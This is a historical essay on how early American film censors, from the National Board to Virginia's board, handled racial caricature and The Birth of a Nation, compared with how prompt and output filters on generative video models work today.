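# Lessons from Early Cinema Censorship for Governing Generative Video Models

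## How did films reach audiences, and how does generated video?

Film censorship laws in the United States began in 1897, when Maine banned the showing of prizefight films. In 1907, Chicago passed the first American law requiring officials to review films before the public saw them, and its police chief decided which films the city's theatres could show. The last state censorship board, Maryland's, closed in 1981. In the years between, city and state boards licensed films before theatres could show them, a private body called the National Board also reviewed films, and from the 1930s Hollywood applied its own rulebook, the Production Code. All three systems had to deal with racial caricature, meaning a depiction that reduces a racial or ethnic group to a demeaning stock type, whatever its maker intended. The same problem has returned with generative video models, AI systems that produce video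 from a text prompt, an image or another video.

A rule about pictures works only where somebody handles the picture. Those points were different for a reel of film in 1915 than they are for an AI-generated clip now, and much of the later argument depends on this difference.

### A print's journey around 1915

Most films of the time were short. *American cinema in the 1910s*, from the Wisconsin Center for Film and Theater Research, dates the "one-reel era" from 1908 to 1914. A reel was 1,000 feet of film and ran for eleven to seventeen minutes. Suppose the print is a one-reel comedy on the programme of the Mutual Film Corporation, a distributor that left a detailed account of its trade when it sued Ohio over the state's censorship law.

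The studio developed the negative, made a trial positive from it and spliced the scenes together. The result usually ran too long, according to the 1916 manual *Technique of the photoplay*, so a cutter trimmed it to about a thousand feet. The studio then marked the cuts on the negative, printed the scenes one by one and spliced them into complete reels. It might make as many as 100 copies of a single film.

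Those copies went to exchanges, businesses that bought films from the makers and rented them to theatres by the day or longer. Theatres had previously bought prints outright, which stopped making sense once audiences expected a new show every day. No exchange in the country could rent out a film before its release day. Theatres paid the most to show a film on that day, the "first run", less for the second run the next day, and less still as the film aged. The abridged ruling in Digital History's *Mutual Film Corp. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915) describes exchanges as "circulating libraries" and states that one print "serves in many theaters from day to day until it is worn out." Mutual was selling about 56 prints a week to exchanges in Ohio, at roughly $100 each, and renting more into the state from Detroit, where it held at least 2,500 reels.

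The National Board usually saw the film before any of this renting began. The Board grew out of a crisis in New York, where on 24 December 1908 Mayor George McClellan closed every nickelodeon (a cheap storefront cinema) operating under a common show licence, citing danger and immorality. The owners asked the People's Institute, a reform organisation on the Lower East Side, for help. *In Defense of the Moving Pictures* (Rosenbloom, 1992) recounts that the Institute's leaders opposed legal censorship and instead offered voluntary review, with a seal of approval that producers could use in their advertising. A New York board started work in March 1909, and by June it had become national, with the biggest manufacturers submitting their films.

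The Board had no legal power, but producers who ignored it had trouble distributing their films. Its chairman, Frederic Howe, explained the method to Congress in 1914, in testimony reprinted in the House Committee on Education's *Motion Picture Commission* (1978). Each week the Board sent about 360 mayors, police chiefs and interested groups a circular listing the cuts it had ordered and the films it had condemned. If a producer released a film without the required cuts, cities, states and exchanges rejected it. The Board also urged local officials to concentrate on films that it had changed, condemned or never seen, so that they didn't have to watch everything.

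Howe reported that the Board inspected 7,000 reels, covering 5,700 subjects, in 1913. It condemned 53 outright and required changes in about 400 more, or some 7 per cent. Other accounts give almost the same totals for the Board's first five years, so one of the two periods is probably wrong. Producers could appeal to the Board's general committee, whose decision was final. The cuts came out of the negative, so the removed footage was missing from every copy in the country.

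In states with censorship boards, films went to the board next. Ohio's 1913 law required distributors to show each film to the state board and pay a fee before delivering it to a theatre. The board could pass only films that were, in its judgment, "of a moral, educational, or amusing and harmless character", a standard that did not mention race. Approved films got a stamp, and the law set a penalty for each showing of an unapproved film. Mutual complained that the board could not work fast enough. Delay was expensive because a reel lost value from its release day onward, and Mutual expected to bear the cost itself, since theatres would not hire uncensored films. Cuts, which censors called eliminations, applied only in the state that demanded them.

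Even after a state board licensed a film, other authorities in the state could impose stricter rules, though they could not permit a film the board had refused, as Donald Young explained in *Motion pictures; a study in social legislation* (1922). Only the courts could overturn a refusal. In Chicago, the police chief reviewed films before release under the 1907 ordinance, which made no exception for artistic merit, according to Piepenburg's *Not Yet Rated* (2018). A city without a board could still send the police to stop a show, or suspend the theatre's licence.

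Theatre owners could make the final cuts to a film. *Pictorial beauty on the screen* (1923) quotes a press notice in which a large Broadway theatre boasted that it seldom showed a film as it had arrived, because its staff went through "every foot" and removed or rearranged material as they saw fit. Fire and breakage also destroyed footage. Two audiences in the same month could see noticeably different versions of one film.

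Distributors often "road-showed" long features instead of sending them through exchanges. They rented a theatre or opera house in one city for weeks or months, charged higher prices, and then moved on to the next. *The Birth of a Nation*, D. W. Griffith's 1915 epic glorifying the Ku Klux Klan, was released this way, and *Corporate Organization*, a history of the film companies, records that exhibitors could not yet get it on the open market that spring. As a result, the fight over such a film moved with it from city to city.

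### The stock types on the reels

Film companies took their racial types from the stage and cheap novels, because a silent picture lasting a quarter of an hour needed characters that audiences could recognise at once.

Film took the stereotype of the grinning, idle thief from minstrel shows, in which white performers in blackface had mocked Black Americans since the 1830s. In the Edison company's *The Watermelon Patch* (1905), Black characters steal melons and feast on them in a cabin until white pursuers smoke them out. The stereotype of the loyal, self-sacrificing slave came from stage melodrama, especially the many productions of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. *The Birth of a Nation*, which Griffith based on Thomas Dixon's fiction, was the most famous film to portray Black men as a sexual threat to white women.

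Films stereotyped Mexicans as the treacherous bandits of Western dime novels. Essanay even put a slur for Mexicans in the title of *Broncho Billy and the Greaser* (1914), which sets its cowboy hero against a vengeful Mexican villain.

Film portrayals of Asian men drew on "yellow peril" stories, in which a polished, wealthy foreigner hides his cruelty and lust. In Cecil B. DeMille's *The Cheat* (1915), the Japanese actor Sessue Hayakawa plays an ivory dealer who lends money to a white society woman. When she tries to repay him with cash instead of sex, he brands her shoulder.

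Native Americans appeared either as noble and doomed or as raiders, two types familiar from frontier melodrama and popular fiction. Griffith's *The Battle at Elderbush Gulch* (1913) is a raiding story. A quarrel over pet dogs that Native characters want to eat leads to a massacre and a siege, which the cavalry ends.

### A clip's journey now

When someone types "a street market in Mexico City at noon" into a video app, much of what appears on the screen depends on work the developer did months before.

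That work starts with training data, a very large collection of video clips paired with written descriptions. Developers gather the clips from the web, licensed libraries and their own platforms, and often use another AI system to write the descriptions. They also remove some material, such as poor-quality clips and pornography. The old films described above are in the public domain in the United States, so anyone there may copy them into such a collection. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a particular commercial model was trained on them, because companies rarely publish what they used.

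In training, the developer adds random noise to the clips and repeatedly adjusts the model until it can predict, given the description, what to remove to get the picture back. The result is a set of numbers, the model's parameters, which record how words tend to go with shapes, faces, clothes and movements. An inspector can't watch them like a library of clips, although models do sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data closely. A censor in 1915 had a finished reel to judge, but a generated clip doesn't exist until somebody asks for it.

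A user's request usually goes through a prompt filter, which automatically checks what the user has asked for. A simple filter looks for forbidden words. A more capable one uses a language model to judge the meaning of the whole request, along with any picture the user has uploaded. The service may refuse the request or change its wording without telling the user. Many services also rewrite short prompts into long ones, because video models do better with detail, so "a street market" may reach the model with a time of day, a camera angle and people that the user never mentioned.

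The model then starts from random noise and, guided by the text, removes it in steps until a few seconds of video are left. Different starting noise produces a different clip, so ten people who type the same sentence will get ten different videos of a market.

Before the user sees the clip, another automatic system, the output filter, may check it for things the company forbids, typically by examining a sample of the frames and any sound. The company decides how likely a violation must be before the filter blocks the clip. A low threshold leads to over-blocking, the refusal or removal of legitimate material because it resembles what a rule forbids. If the clip passes, the service may attach a provenance label, which can be a visible mark, a hidden watermark or an attached record showing that AI made the video.

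The app then delivers the clip, and some apps also publish it in their own feed, with rules and a button for reporting abuse. Most clips that reach a wide audience do so after someone downloads them and posts them on a social platform. The platform has its own rules and filters, and a ranking system that determines how many people see each post. The platform generally acts after a clip is posted, by which time other users may have saved copies. An attached record often disappears when a platform re-encodes the file, and a user can crop out a visible mark.

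A company that hosts its own model can change a filter in an afternoon. The change applies to every user unless the company sets different rules for different countries, which gives it a wider reach than any film censor had. Most of these checkpoints disappear when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's filters. The developer's choices about training data still shape what the model produces, but users can train it further on material they choose. After that, the first outside party able to stop a clip may be the platform where it is posted.

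### Two ways to get a caricature

Racial caricature can enter a clip from either end of this chain. A requested caricature is one that a user deliberately asks for, such as a minstrel figure with a stolen watermelon. A default stereotype is one that the model adds without being asked. If the clip of the Mexico City market is full of sombreros, moustaches and dozing men that the user never mentioned, they came from the training data, or perhaps from the rewritten prompt.

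The distinction matters because a prompt filter can catch only what is in the text. It can catch a request for a minstrel figure, though users learn to describe the figure without using the forbidden words. The market prompt contains nothing to catch, so an output filter would have to recognise the stereotype in the pictures, but a single man in a sombrero may be innocent, and the pattern shows only across many clips. In some cases the model supplies the stereotype and the user selects it, for example by running a neutral prompt thirty times and posting the most demeaning result with a caption.

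### Dates

- **1907:** Chicago gives its police chief the power to review films before the public sees them. The Illinois Supreme Court upholds the ordinance in 1909, and other cities copy it.
- **1911 to 1922:** States set up boards of their own. Pennsylvania legislates first, in 1911, followed by Ohio and Kansas in 1913, Maryland in 1916, New York in 1921 and Virginia in 1922. Laura Wittern-Keller's *Freedom of the Screen* counts seven states by adding Massachusetts, along with more than a hundred cities. *What shocked the censors!* (1933) counts six, because Massachusetts censored only films shown on Sundays.
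- **1915:** In the Mutual case the US Supreme Court upholds Ohio's law, calling film exhibition "a business, pure and simple" and no part of the press.
- **1930 and 1934:** Hollywood's trade association adopts the Production Code in 1930. In 1934 it creates the Production Code Administration to review scripts and finished films and to grant or refuse a seal.
- **1952:** In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* the Supreme Court reverses its position of 1915 and brings films under the First Amendment.
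- **1968:** The industry replaces the Code with age ratings.
- **2024 to 2026:** Video models reach the general public. OpenAI previews Sora in February 2024 and opens it to paying users that December. In 2025 Alibaba releases the open-weight model Wan 2.1, Google brings out Veo 3, which generates sound along with the picture, and OpenAI launches a Sora app with a social feed. By 2026 both hosted services and downloadable models are in wide use.

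## How did state and city censors treat race on screen?

From August 1922, Virginia required a licence from a three-person board in Richmond to show a film for money. The board's files, which historians have studied closely, are the best source on how censors handled race, a subject the state's law never mentioned.

### Three censors and a fee

The governor appointed the board's members to four-year terms with the Senate's consent. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to regulate motion picture films and reels* (1922) required them to be "well qualified by education and experience". The first three were a former secretary of the Board of Education, a tax collector and a novelist. Melissa Ooten, who wrote a book about the board, says in WHRO's *The Virginia Board of Censors operated for 40 years* that seats often went to older white women and to people loyal to the Democratic Party, which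 controlled the state. Some of the women served for decades.

Distributors in Virginia applied in writing and paid a dollar for every thousand feet of film, plus 50 cents for each extra copy. Maryland charged twice as much, according to the Maryland State Archives. Virginia's fees went into a fund that paid the censors $2,400 a year each, so the board needed fees from about 7,200 reels a year to cover their salaries.

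After watching a film, the censors could license it, demand cuts or refuse it. If only two were present and they disagreed, the state superintendent of public instruction cast the deciding vote. The censors had to give written reasons for a refusal and describe each rejected part. The distributor could then ask all the members to watch the film again in his presence and, if that failed, appeal to the circuit court in Richmond. An exhibitor who broke the law was fined $25 to $50 for a first offence and up to $100 after that, with each day's showing counted as a separate offence. The law also covered posters and banners.

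The act let the board pass newsreels without watching them. It also required the board to pass any film that had already played in Virginia, provided the owner applied within thirty days of the law taking effect. The board could not view these films first, though it could revoke their permits later. Two decades of older films, including those with racial stereotypes, could therefore stay in circulation for a fee of 50 cents a reel.

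Censors also used methods that no statute described. Scott (2007), in *Race and the Struggle for Cinematic Meaning*, found in the records of several states that some boards punished a distributor by delaying a decision, or privately asked a studio to withdraw a film and revise it. Maryland sent inspectors to about 400 theatres a month, and they usually found around 25 violations. Distributors' territories crossed state lines, so a board's cuts often affected audiences in other states. For years after sound arrived, Virginia's board could not play soundtracks and had to ask distributors for transcripts.

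### What "incite to crime" could mean

Virginia's censors had to license a film unless it was "obscene, indecent, immoral, inhuman" or likely to "corrupt morals or incite to crime". Maryland's censors had to approve films that were "moral and proper" and refuse those that tended to "debase or corrupt morals; or incite to crime". Such broad wording left the decision to each board's members. When Virginia asked other states about *Baby Face*, a 1933 film about a woman who sleeps her way up through a bank, Kansas saw nothing wrong with it and Ohio said it had rejected it, according to the Library of Virginia.

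According to the historian J. Douglas Smith, as summarised in the Zinn Education Project's *Virginia Censorship Board Ceases Operations*, Kansas, Maryland, Ohio and Pennsylvania barred racially inflammatory, prejudicial or abusive content, while New York's law did not address race. The general tests in the Ohio and Maryland laws refer only to morals, harm and crime, so the boards in those states probably barred racial abuse through their own guidelines. Scott writes that many boards named race in their "laws or standards", which leaves open how often legislatures had voted on the matter.

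Officials were already using general rules for racial ends before most of these boards existed. On 4 July 1910 Jack Johnson, the Black heavyweight champion, knocked out Jim Jeffries, a white former champion who had come out of retirement to reclaim the title "for the white race". White mobs then attacked Black people around the country. At least 19 people died and hundreds more were injured, most of them Black, according to American University's *Jack Johnson, the Fight of the Century, and Race in America*.

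Twelve film companies formed a syndicate and spent between $200,000 and $250,000 on filming the Johnson-Jeffries fight. *Harper's Weekly* expected the film to take in at least a million dollars. Within three days of the knockout, states and cities across the country announced that they would not allow the film to be shown. *The Johnson-Jeffries Fight 100 Years Thence* (Orbach, 2010) recounts that one of the syndicate's leaders, the film pioneer Siegmund Lubin, promised to fight in the courts, but a day later the syndicate announced that it would not show the film anywhere officials had forbidden it. A win against one city would not have lifted the ban in the next, and the companies could not afford to sue them all.

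Most states outlawed prizefighting, and Orbach's *Prizefighting and the Birth of Movie Censorship* traces bans on fight films back to 1897, so officials in 1910 already had a moral objection available. But the trade's own forecasts make it hard to believe that morals decided the matter. The film would have been equally brutal whoever won, yet weeks before the fight *The Moving Picture World* predicted that it would be a "gold mine" if Jeffries won and worth comparatively little if Johnson did. A member of the syndicate told reporters much the same thing afterwards.

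Congress followed in 1912 with a law against carrying fight films across state lines. It applied to every boxer and lasted from 31 July 1912 until 1940, according to a 1940 trade-paper report reprinted by the blog Big V Riot Squad (2019). Johnson's victories also shaped the first state censorship board, in Pennsylvania. Scott found in the legislature's journal a January 1911 bill to ban prizefight films. It failed, but a modified version later passed and created the board.

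Virginia's censors applied the same reasoning in 1935, when they rejected the film of Joe Louis, who was Black, beating the white boxer Max Baer. According to the Library of Virginia, they rejected it because showing it might "incite crime". The film did not urge anyone to commit a crime, so the censors were objecting to how they predicted people might react to a Black man's victory.

### "Friction" in Virginia

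Virginia's board wrote in an annual report, which Smith quotes: "Every scene or subtitle calculated to produce friction between the races is eliminated." The board never defined friction, but Smith's reading of the files shows that the censors objected to contact between Black and white characters that looked too friendly or intimate. They also cut scenes that suggested violence between the races and rejected films that showed white people in a bad light.

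Under the rule against friction, a Black character could hardly appear beside a white one as a friend, lover, enemy or victim. Smith lists the parts that the board did accept: the faithful servant, the ignorant child and the loathsome criminal. The rule therefore removed many of the portrayals that might have competed with racial caricature. It left the caricatures alone because white censors did not count the offence that Black viewers took as friction.

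The board enforced on screen the racial separation that the legislature was writing into law. The Racial Integrity Act of 1924 tightened Virginia's ban on marriage across racial lines. Under the act, nobody with any Black ancestry, or more than one-sixteenth Native American ancestry, counted as white. The Public Assemblages Act of 1926 required segregation at entertainments and public meetings. Ooten describes the board as the "cultural arm" of this programme, and the censors themselves cited the marriage law when they refused a film.

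Between 1922 and 1966, Virginia's censorship board examined more than 52,000 films, ordered changes to more than 2,000 and rejected 157, of which 38 later won approval. Northern Virginia Magazine's *This Major African-American Filmmaker Went to War With Virginia's Racist Censorship Board* reports that the board had changed 2,292 of 49,082 films by June 1958, a little under 5 per cent. Neither count separates race from sex, the censors' other main concern, so they don't show how many films lost a scene for causing "friction". The totals also exclude whatever studios left out to avoid trouble. Scott argues that the mere threat of state censorship led the industry to censor itself.

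Black audiences in Virginia knew that censors were cutting films. Scott interviewed people who had gone to the cinema in those years, and Roy Battle of Richmond remembered friends saying, "Man, they cut that movie." Mary Lewis, also from Richmond, took a church bus to New York to see films that censors had cut less heavily.

### Oscar Micheaux

Oscar Micheaux, the most prolific Black director of the period, dealt with censors for most of his career. He founded a film company in 1918 and made "race films", which had Black casts and played mainly to Black audiences. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Oscar Micheaux's Cinematic Legacy*, counts 43 films, of which fewer than fifteen survive.

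Micheaux's *Within Our Gates* (1920) follows Sylvia Landry, a teacher who goes north to raise money for a school for Black children. A flashback shows a white mob lynching her adoptive parents after a false accusation of murder. A white man then tries to rape her, and stops only when a scar on her chest reveals that she is his daughter. Micheaux was reversing the sexual threat in *The Birth of a Nation*, where Black men threaten white women.

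Oscar Micheaux made *Within Our Gates* in Chicago, where riots had broken out in July 1919 after the killing of Eugene Williams, a Black teenager stoned at the lakefront. The city's censors rejected the film because they feared it would set off another riot. They changed their minds after a second screening for journalists, politicians and prominent Black residents, who argued that the film dealt with horrors that needed reform, according to TCM's article on the film. Its depiction of lynching could still keep it off screens elsewhere. A theatre owner in Shreveport, Louisiana, refused to book it and called it very dangerous.

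The film faced opposition in Chicago despite its permit. An interracial group from the Methodist Episcopal Ministers' Alliance protested against it, largely because of Ned, a Black preacher who plays the fool for white men and privately despises himself for it. When the film opened at the Vendome Theatre in January 1920, about 1,200 feet of it was missing, or thirteen to twenty minutes at the usual speeds. Micheaux blamed the cut on "agitation on the part of certain Race people (who have not even seen it)". By the end of the month he was advertising the film with the footage restored and boasting that it had taken "two solid months to get by the Censor Board".

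Most of this story comes from the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper that praised the film and sold Micheaux advertising space. Rosenfeld points out that some of the paper's columnists also worked as booking agents, so its portrayal of the protesters as ignorant calls for some caution. It is still clear that Black Chicagoans helped get the film past the censors and that some of the people who then wanted it cut were also Black. A board that consulted Black residents would have heard both opinions, though Chicago's board at least had some to consult.

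In 1924 Oscar Micheaux showed *Birthright* in Virginia without submitting it to the state's censors. The prints carried a Virginia seal, and Evan Chesterman, one of the censors, concluded that Micheaux had taken it from an approved film. The board fined him. That July he submitted *A Son of Satan*, and the censors rejected it over its references to interracial sex, its race riot and its scenes of Black and white people mixing in places such as dance halls. Virginia's censorship act gave applicants the right to a second examination, but the board refused him one because he had ignored its letters about *Birthright*. He paid a fine and made cuts, and the board licensed the film. Chesterman reported in 1925 that the board had disciplined Micheaux's company for its "infelicitous, not to say dangerous, treatment of the race question".

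The worst of these disputes was over *The House Behind the Cedars*, which Micheaux adapted from a 1900 novel by the Black writer Charles W. Chesnutt. In the story, a mixed-race woman passes for white and becomes engaged to a rich white man. Such a story could reach white readers without much trouble when the novel came out, but Virginia's censors decided that on film it "at least indirectly contravenes the spirit of the recently enacted anti-miscegenation law". They held a special screening and invited six other white people to advise them, including Walter Plecker, the official who enforced the Racial Integrity Act.

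Micheaux objected that the board had asked no Black person to attend. He also pointed out that the book had been in print for decades and that the film had played elsewhere without incident. On the risk of riots, he wrote, "There has been but one picture that incited the colored people to riot", and it was *The Birth of a Nation*. Virginia's board took no action against Griffith's film, which continued to play in the state and returned in the 1930s with a soundtrack. This comparison is the strongest evidence that "friction" did not mean disorder in general, since the board left alone the film that had a record of causing it.

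Accounts disagree about when this happened. The Zinn Education Project dates the film to 1927, but the San Francisco Silent Film Festival dates Micheaux's reply to 1925, and the board's reference to a "recently enacted" law fits the earlier year better. Micheaux made some cuts and the board licensed the film, which he then showed only in Black theatres. Arthur James, a white official who had attended the screening, had not criticised the film harshly enough for the board, and someone passed his comments to John Powell, leader of the white-supremacist Anglo-Saxon Clubs. Powell's supporters campaigned against James, but he kept his career.

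Ooten's *Screen strife* (2005) found that Micheaux also evaded the board by regularly working with theatre owners to show banned films to Black audiences in Virginia. His cuts and covert screenings make it hard to say what any particular audience saw. The only known print of *Within Our Gates* turned up in Spain in the 1970s under the title *La Negra*, and nobody can be sure how closely it matches the version Chicago's censors watched.

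### When anti-racist films caused "racial hatred"

Virginia's censors applied the idea of racial friction to more than relations between Black and white people. In 1939 they licensed *Hitler, Beast of Berlin*, a drama about a German couple and the underground resistance to the Nazis, and revoked the licence a few days later. They wrote that "nothing could be more productive of racial hatred and resentment" than a film that made the German government look so brutal, and predicted "a clash of the races", bloodshed and possibly sabotage.

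The distributor's case reached a judge, who ordered a viewing. The board then agreed to let the film play as *Goose Step*, the title of the story it was based on. By 1942 the United States was at war with Germany, and Virginia newspapers were again advertising the film as *Hitler, Beast of Berlin*. The board had used the language of a rule against racial hatred to protect a racist government from criticism, reasoning that criticism would make people angry with Germans.

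Virginia banned *The Burning Cross*, a 1947 film attacking the Ku Klux Klan. By then, Ooten writes, many Virginians no longer accepted the state censorship board's authority, and a wide range of groups protested. In the 1920s and 1930s, objections like those of the filmmaker Oscar Micheaux had rarely won more than a chance to cut the film.

### Memphis and Atlanta

Scott describes the city censors of Memphis and Atlanta as more openly segregationist than the state boards she studied. She suggests one reason is that they answered less directly to state politics and policy. Lloyd Binford, who ran the Memphis board, refused to approve the children's comedy *Curley* in 1947 because it showed Black and white pupils sharing a classroom.

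In 1949 Atlanta's sole censor, Christine Smith, banned *Lost Boundaries*, in which a Black doctor's family passes for white in a New England town. The same year she approved a cut version of *Pinky*, about a Black nurse who has passed for white. *Pinky* came from a major studio, which may have helped. It also ends with the heroine giving up her white fiancé and staying in the South to work among Black people, an outcome segregationists could accept.

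### Did northern boards remove caricature?

If four states really barred racially abusive material, their boards should have been cutting minstrel figures and slurs. Scott found that some boards objected to racial epithets, but the surviving records contain no evidence that others ever removed one. Because this finding concerns words, we can infer little from it about how boards treated racial stereotypes such as thieves with watermelons or treacherous Mexicans.

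In all the states she examined, most cuts that involved race were of "natives" dancing or appearing with breasts or genitals exposed. Such scenes often showed colonised people as spectacle, so cutting one might also have removed a stereotype. But the records suggest that censors objected to the nudity, and they would presumably have passed a clothed version of the same stereotype.

Much of the northern evidence is also missing. Pennsylvania threw away about 200 cubic feet of its censorship records. In Ohio, Scott could analyse rejected films only for 1945 to 1952. She studied all of New York's eliminations from 1930 to 1960, but not the examiners' supporting papers, and her period begins after the silent comedies in which many of these stock types had appeared. New York kept by far the best records, but its law did not address race, so it is a poor place to study how a rule against racial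 abuse worked in practice. New York State Archives' *License application case files* lists about 73,000 files, one for each film that a distributor submitted from 1921 to 1965, each with the examiner's report. A count of the caricatures that New York's examiners let through, and any they cut, would have to start with these files.

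## Could censorship stop The Birth of a Nation?

In 1915, Black Americans across the country asked mayors, magistrates and censorship boards to ban *The Birth of a Nation* or cut its worst scenes. They lost in most places, but Ohio and Kansas banned it for years. Those two bans are the clearest cases of American censors acting against a film because it demeaned Black people.

### What the film showed

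The film follows two white families, one northern and one southern, through the Civil War and Reconstruction, when Black men in the South first voted and held office. Most of the protests concerned the second half, which *'I Will Build a Black Empire'* (Baldwin, 2015) describes in detail. In it, Black voters cheat at the polls while armed Black guards push white men away. Black legislators drink and put their bare feet on the desks of the South Carolina state house, then legalise interracial marriage while staring at white women in the gallery. Gus, a Black soldier, chases Flora, a white girl, until she jumps off a cliff. Silas Lynch, the mixed-race lieutenant governor, tries to force his white patron's daughter to marry him. The Klan lynches Gus, rescues the white families and stops Black men from voting, which the film presents as a happy ending.

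Thomas Dixon, who wrote the novel and play behind the film, later said that its Black characters were meant to create "a feeling of abhorrence in white people" towards Black men. The Black writer James Weldon Johnson thought a film would spread this feeling much further than the novel and play had. In a March 1915 article quoted in EDSITEment's *Birth of a Nation, the NAACP, and Civil Rights*, he wrote that most readers of the novel were already prejudiced and that the stage could not show much of what Dixon described, but that a film could do "incalculable harm".

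The NAACP, a civil rights organisation founded in 1909, had worked mainly on issues such as lynching and housing segregation in southern and border states. It took on the film reluctantly, according to *The Birth of a Nation and the Making of the NAACP* (2010). History Matters' *An NAACP Official Calls for Censorship of The Birth of a Nation* explains that the organisation turned to censors after a boycott failed to win much white support. According to the NAACP's own record, however, it approached the National Board before the film opened in New York.

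### The National Board changes its mind

The NAACP's Los Angeles branch could not stop the film in February 1915 because the National Board had already approved it, which gave local officials a reason to do nothing. The NAACP's New York office asked the Board to reconsider, and *Fighting Race Calumny* (1915), published in the NAACP's magazine *The Crisis*, gives a dated record of what followed.

The Board's chairman, Frederic Howe, arranged a showing for 1 March. The NAACP expected twelve tickets, but the Board's office cut them to two and excluded Black people. Howe said the members disapproved of some incidents in the first part and practically all of the second. The NAACP repeatedly asked for this in writing but never got it. A member then said that the vote had not been official. On 12 March the Board watched a revised version, in which the NAACP's observers found only slight changes.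 Three days later, the Board's office confirmed that the Board had approved the film. Some members told the NAACP that people had cheered the producer when he came into the room.

This account comes from the losing side, but Howe's behaviour supports its claim that the Board was divided. On 30 March he spoke at the hearing where the NAACP's delegation asked New York's mayor to act against the film.

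Fronc (2015) writes in *"Historical Presentation" or "Libel to the Race"?* that the Board also added a title card to fend off protesters and show its commitment to free expression. The card called the film "an historical presentation" that did not reflect on any race "of today". Baldwin credits the card to Griffith instead.

*Local Public Opinion* (2012) cites letters from 1916 to 1920 in which the Board's executive secretary asked Griffith's company to pay the salary and travel expenses of Mary Gray Peck, who had reported to the Board on the fight over censorship in Virginia. The letters show that the Board and the director were on the same side against legal censorship, but they came after the approval, so they don't show that Griffith bought it. The approval also lost the Board the support of the National American Woman Suffrage Association, which refused to help it oppose a censorship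 bill in Pennsylvania.

### New York and Boston

In New York the NAACP first went to the police court, arguing that the film was a public nuisance and endangered the peace. Chief Magistrate William McAdoo ruled that he could not stop it unless it led to a breach of the peace. Later that month the city refused the campaigners a permit to march to the mayor's office because the march might lead to a breach of the peace, although the same risk had not been enough to stop the film.

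Mayor John Purroy Mitchel told the delegation on 30 March that he agreed with everything they had said about the film. He said its owners had consented to cut the two scenes that drew most objections, Gus's pursuit of Flora and Lynch's attempt at a forced marriage. He stressed that he had not used any legal power, and that the extent of his power was in doubt. When NAACP members saw the new version on 1 April, both scenes were still there. The producers did shorten the film during its first weeks in New York, but only by about 4 per cent, from 13,058 feet to 12,500, according to the Toronto Film Society's *The Birth of a Nation (1915)*.

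By 17 April the NAACP's secretary, Mary Childs Nerney, had given up on stopping the film in New York. In a letter reprinted by History Matters, she wrote that six weeks of constant effort had "gotten nowhere", and that the film was taking in about $14,000 a day against expenses of about $400.

Boston's mayor, James Michael Curley, also allowed the film after Griffith promised to cut some scenes, according to When and Where in Boston's *Hearing is held on Birth of a Nation at City Hall*. At the hearing Griffith met Moorfield Storey, a lawyer and the NAACP's president. Griffith had reportedly offered $10,000 to charity if Storey could find one unhistorical incident in the film. Storey asked whether a Black lieutenant governor of South Carolina had really locked a white girl in a room and demanded that she marry him. Griffith replied, "Come and see the play."

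On 17 April the Tremont Theatre refused to sell tickets to Black customers. Police arrested eleven people who insisted on buying them, including William Monroe Trotter, editor of the Boston *Guardian*. Two days later about 5,000 people, most of them Black, marched to the State House. When and Where in Boston's *Demonstration against Birth of a Nation is held* recounts that Governor David Walsh tried to prosecute the theatre's owner under a 1910 law against immoral shows. Judge Thomas Dowd found that the film was not immoral and let it continue with minor cuts. The law covered immorality, but the protesters' main complaint was that the film slandered Black people.

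The campaigners then won a new law that gave the mayor, the police commissioner and the chief justice of the municipal court joint power to ban a show in Boston. The three men watched the film and found it "not at all objectionable", according to Mass Moments, a Massachusetts history project. In *"Birth of Nation" Can Now Be Shown in Boston* (1915), the trade paper Motion Picture News joked, "The censors have slipped a cog." The film played 360 times in the city over six and a half months. Opponents did defeat an attempt to bring it back in 1921.

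### Bans that courts and mayors undid

Chicago's newly elected mayor, William Hale Thompson, refused the film a licence in May 1915. The Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Film Censorship* describes the ban as a reward to his Black supporters. The ban lasted about three weeks, and on 6 June a Chicago newspaper ran the headline "Birth of a Nation Wins in Court". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *The Birth of a Nation*, the trial court held that the city's obscenity ordinance was too vague to enforce.

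In California, opponents who sued over the film as a public nuisance lost because they could not show a specific harm to themselves. Minneapolis was an exception. The mayor revoked a theatre's licence for showing the film, and the court refused to intervene because the decision was within his discretion.

Des Moines prohibited plays that aroused "race feeling" under an ordinance that S. Joe Brown, a Black lawyer, had proposed some years earlier. The Crisis reported in June 1915 that the film could not play there. Elsewhere, campaigners had to rely on laws about nuisance, obscenity or immorality, or on the goodwill of a mayor. According to Steve Thornton, who writes about Connecticut's history, Hartford's mayor stopped a run of the film in 1919 because a local committee asked him to and he thought it "a very inopportune time". Such a ban could end whenever the mayor changed his mind or left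 office.

*Birth of a Nation*, an entry by the National Coalition Against Censorship, quotes the lawyer Marjorie Heins, who wrote that more than a dozen localities banned the film. History Matters states that by the end of 1915 distributors could show it almost anywhere in the country. Both can be true, since many of the bans were short.

### Why Ohio and Kansas held out longer

Ohio's censorship board could ban a film statewide before its first showing. The distributor then had to go to court while the film stayed out of theatres, whereas campaigners in New York had to stop a film that was already selling tickets. The US Supreme Court had upheld Ohio's censorship law in February 1915, and the law's requirement that films be "harmless" was broad enough for censors to ban a film for racism if they wanted to.

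Charles H. Williams, speaking for the board, wanted the film banned. He said it would arouse "hatred and prejudice among the coming generation" against Black people and hold back their progress. He argued that the Constitution, which he had sworn to support, guaranteed them equal rights. He also objected that the film revived hatred between North and South.

The producers sent representatives to Ohio, who mostly argued that all censorship was wrong but also presented 76 affidavits from leading Cincinnati citizens who had seen the film and found nothing objectionable in it. The board renewed its ban in 1916, and the Ohio Supreme Court upheld it, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *Ohio Tried to Ban D.W. Griffith's Epic 'Birth of a Nation'*. The film entered the state in February 1917, a month after Governor Frank B. Willis left office. The *Cincinnati Enquirer* called the ban a favour to the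 Black voters who had helped elect Willis. In spring 1915, Willis had the board revoke its approval of another film, whose title was a racial slur, as Black Quotidian's *April 17, 1915* recounts.

Accounts of Ohio's ban put its length at either two years or nearly forty. The shorter figure covers only the first ban. Ohio banned the film again when it returned for its tenth anniversary, and *Lawyers, Bibliographies, and the Klan* (2008), which draws on the state's archives, reports that the ban lasted until 1954 with one brief interruption.

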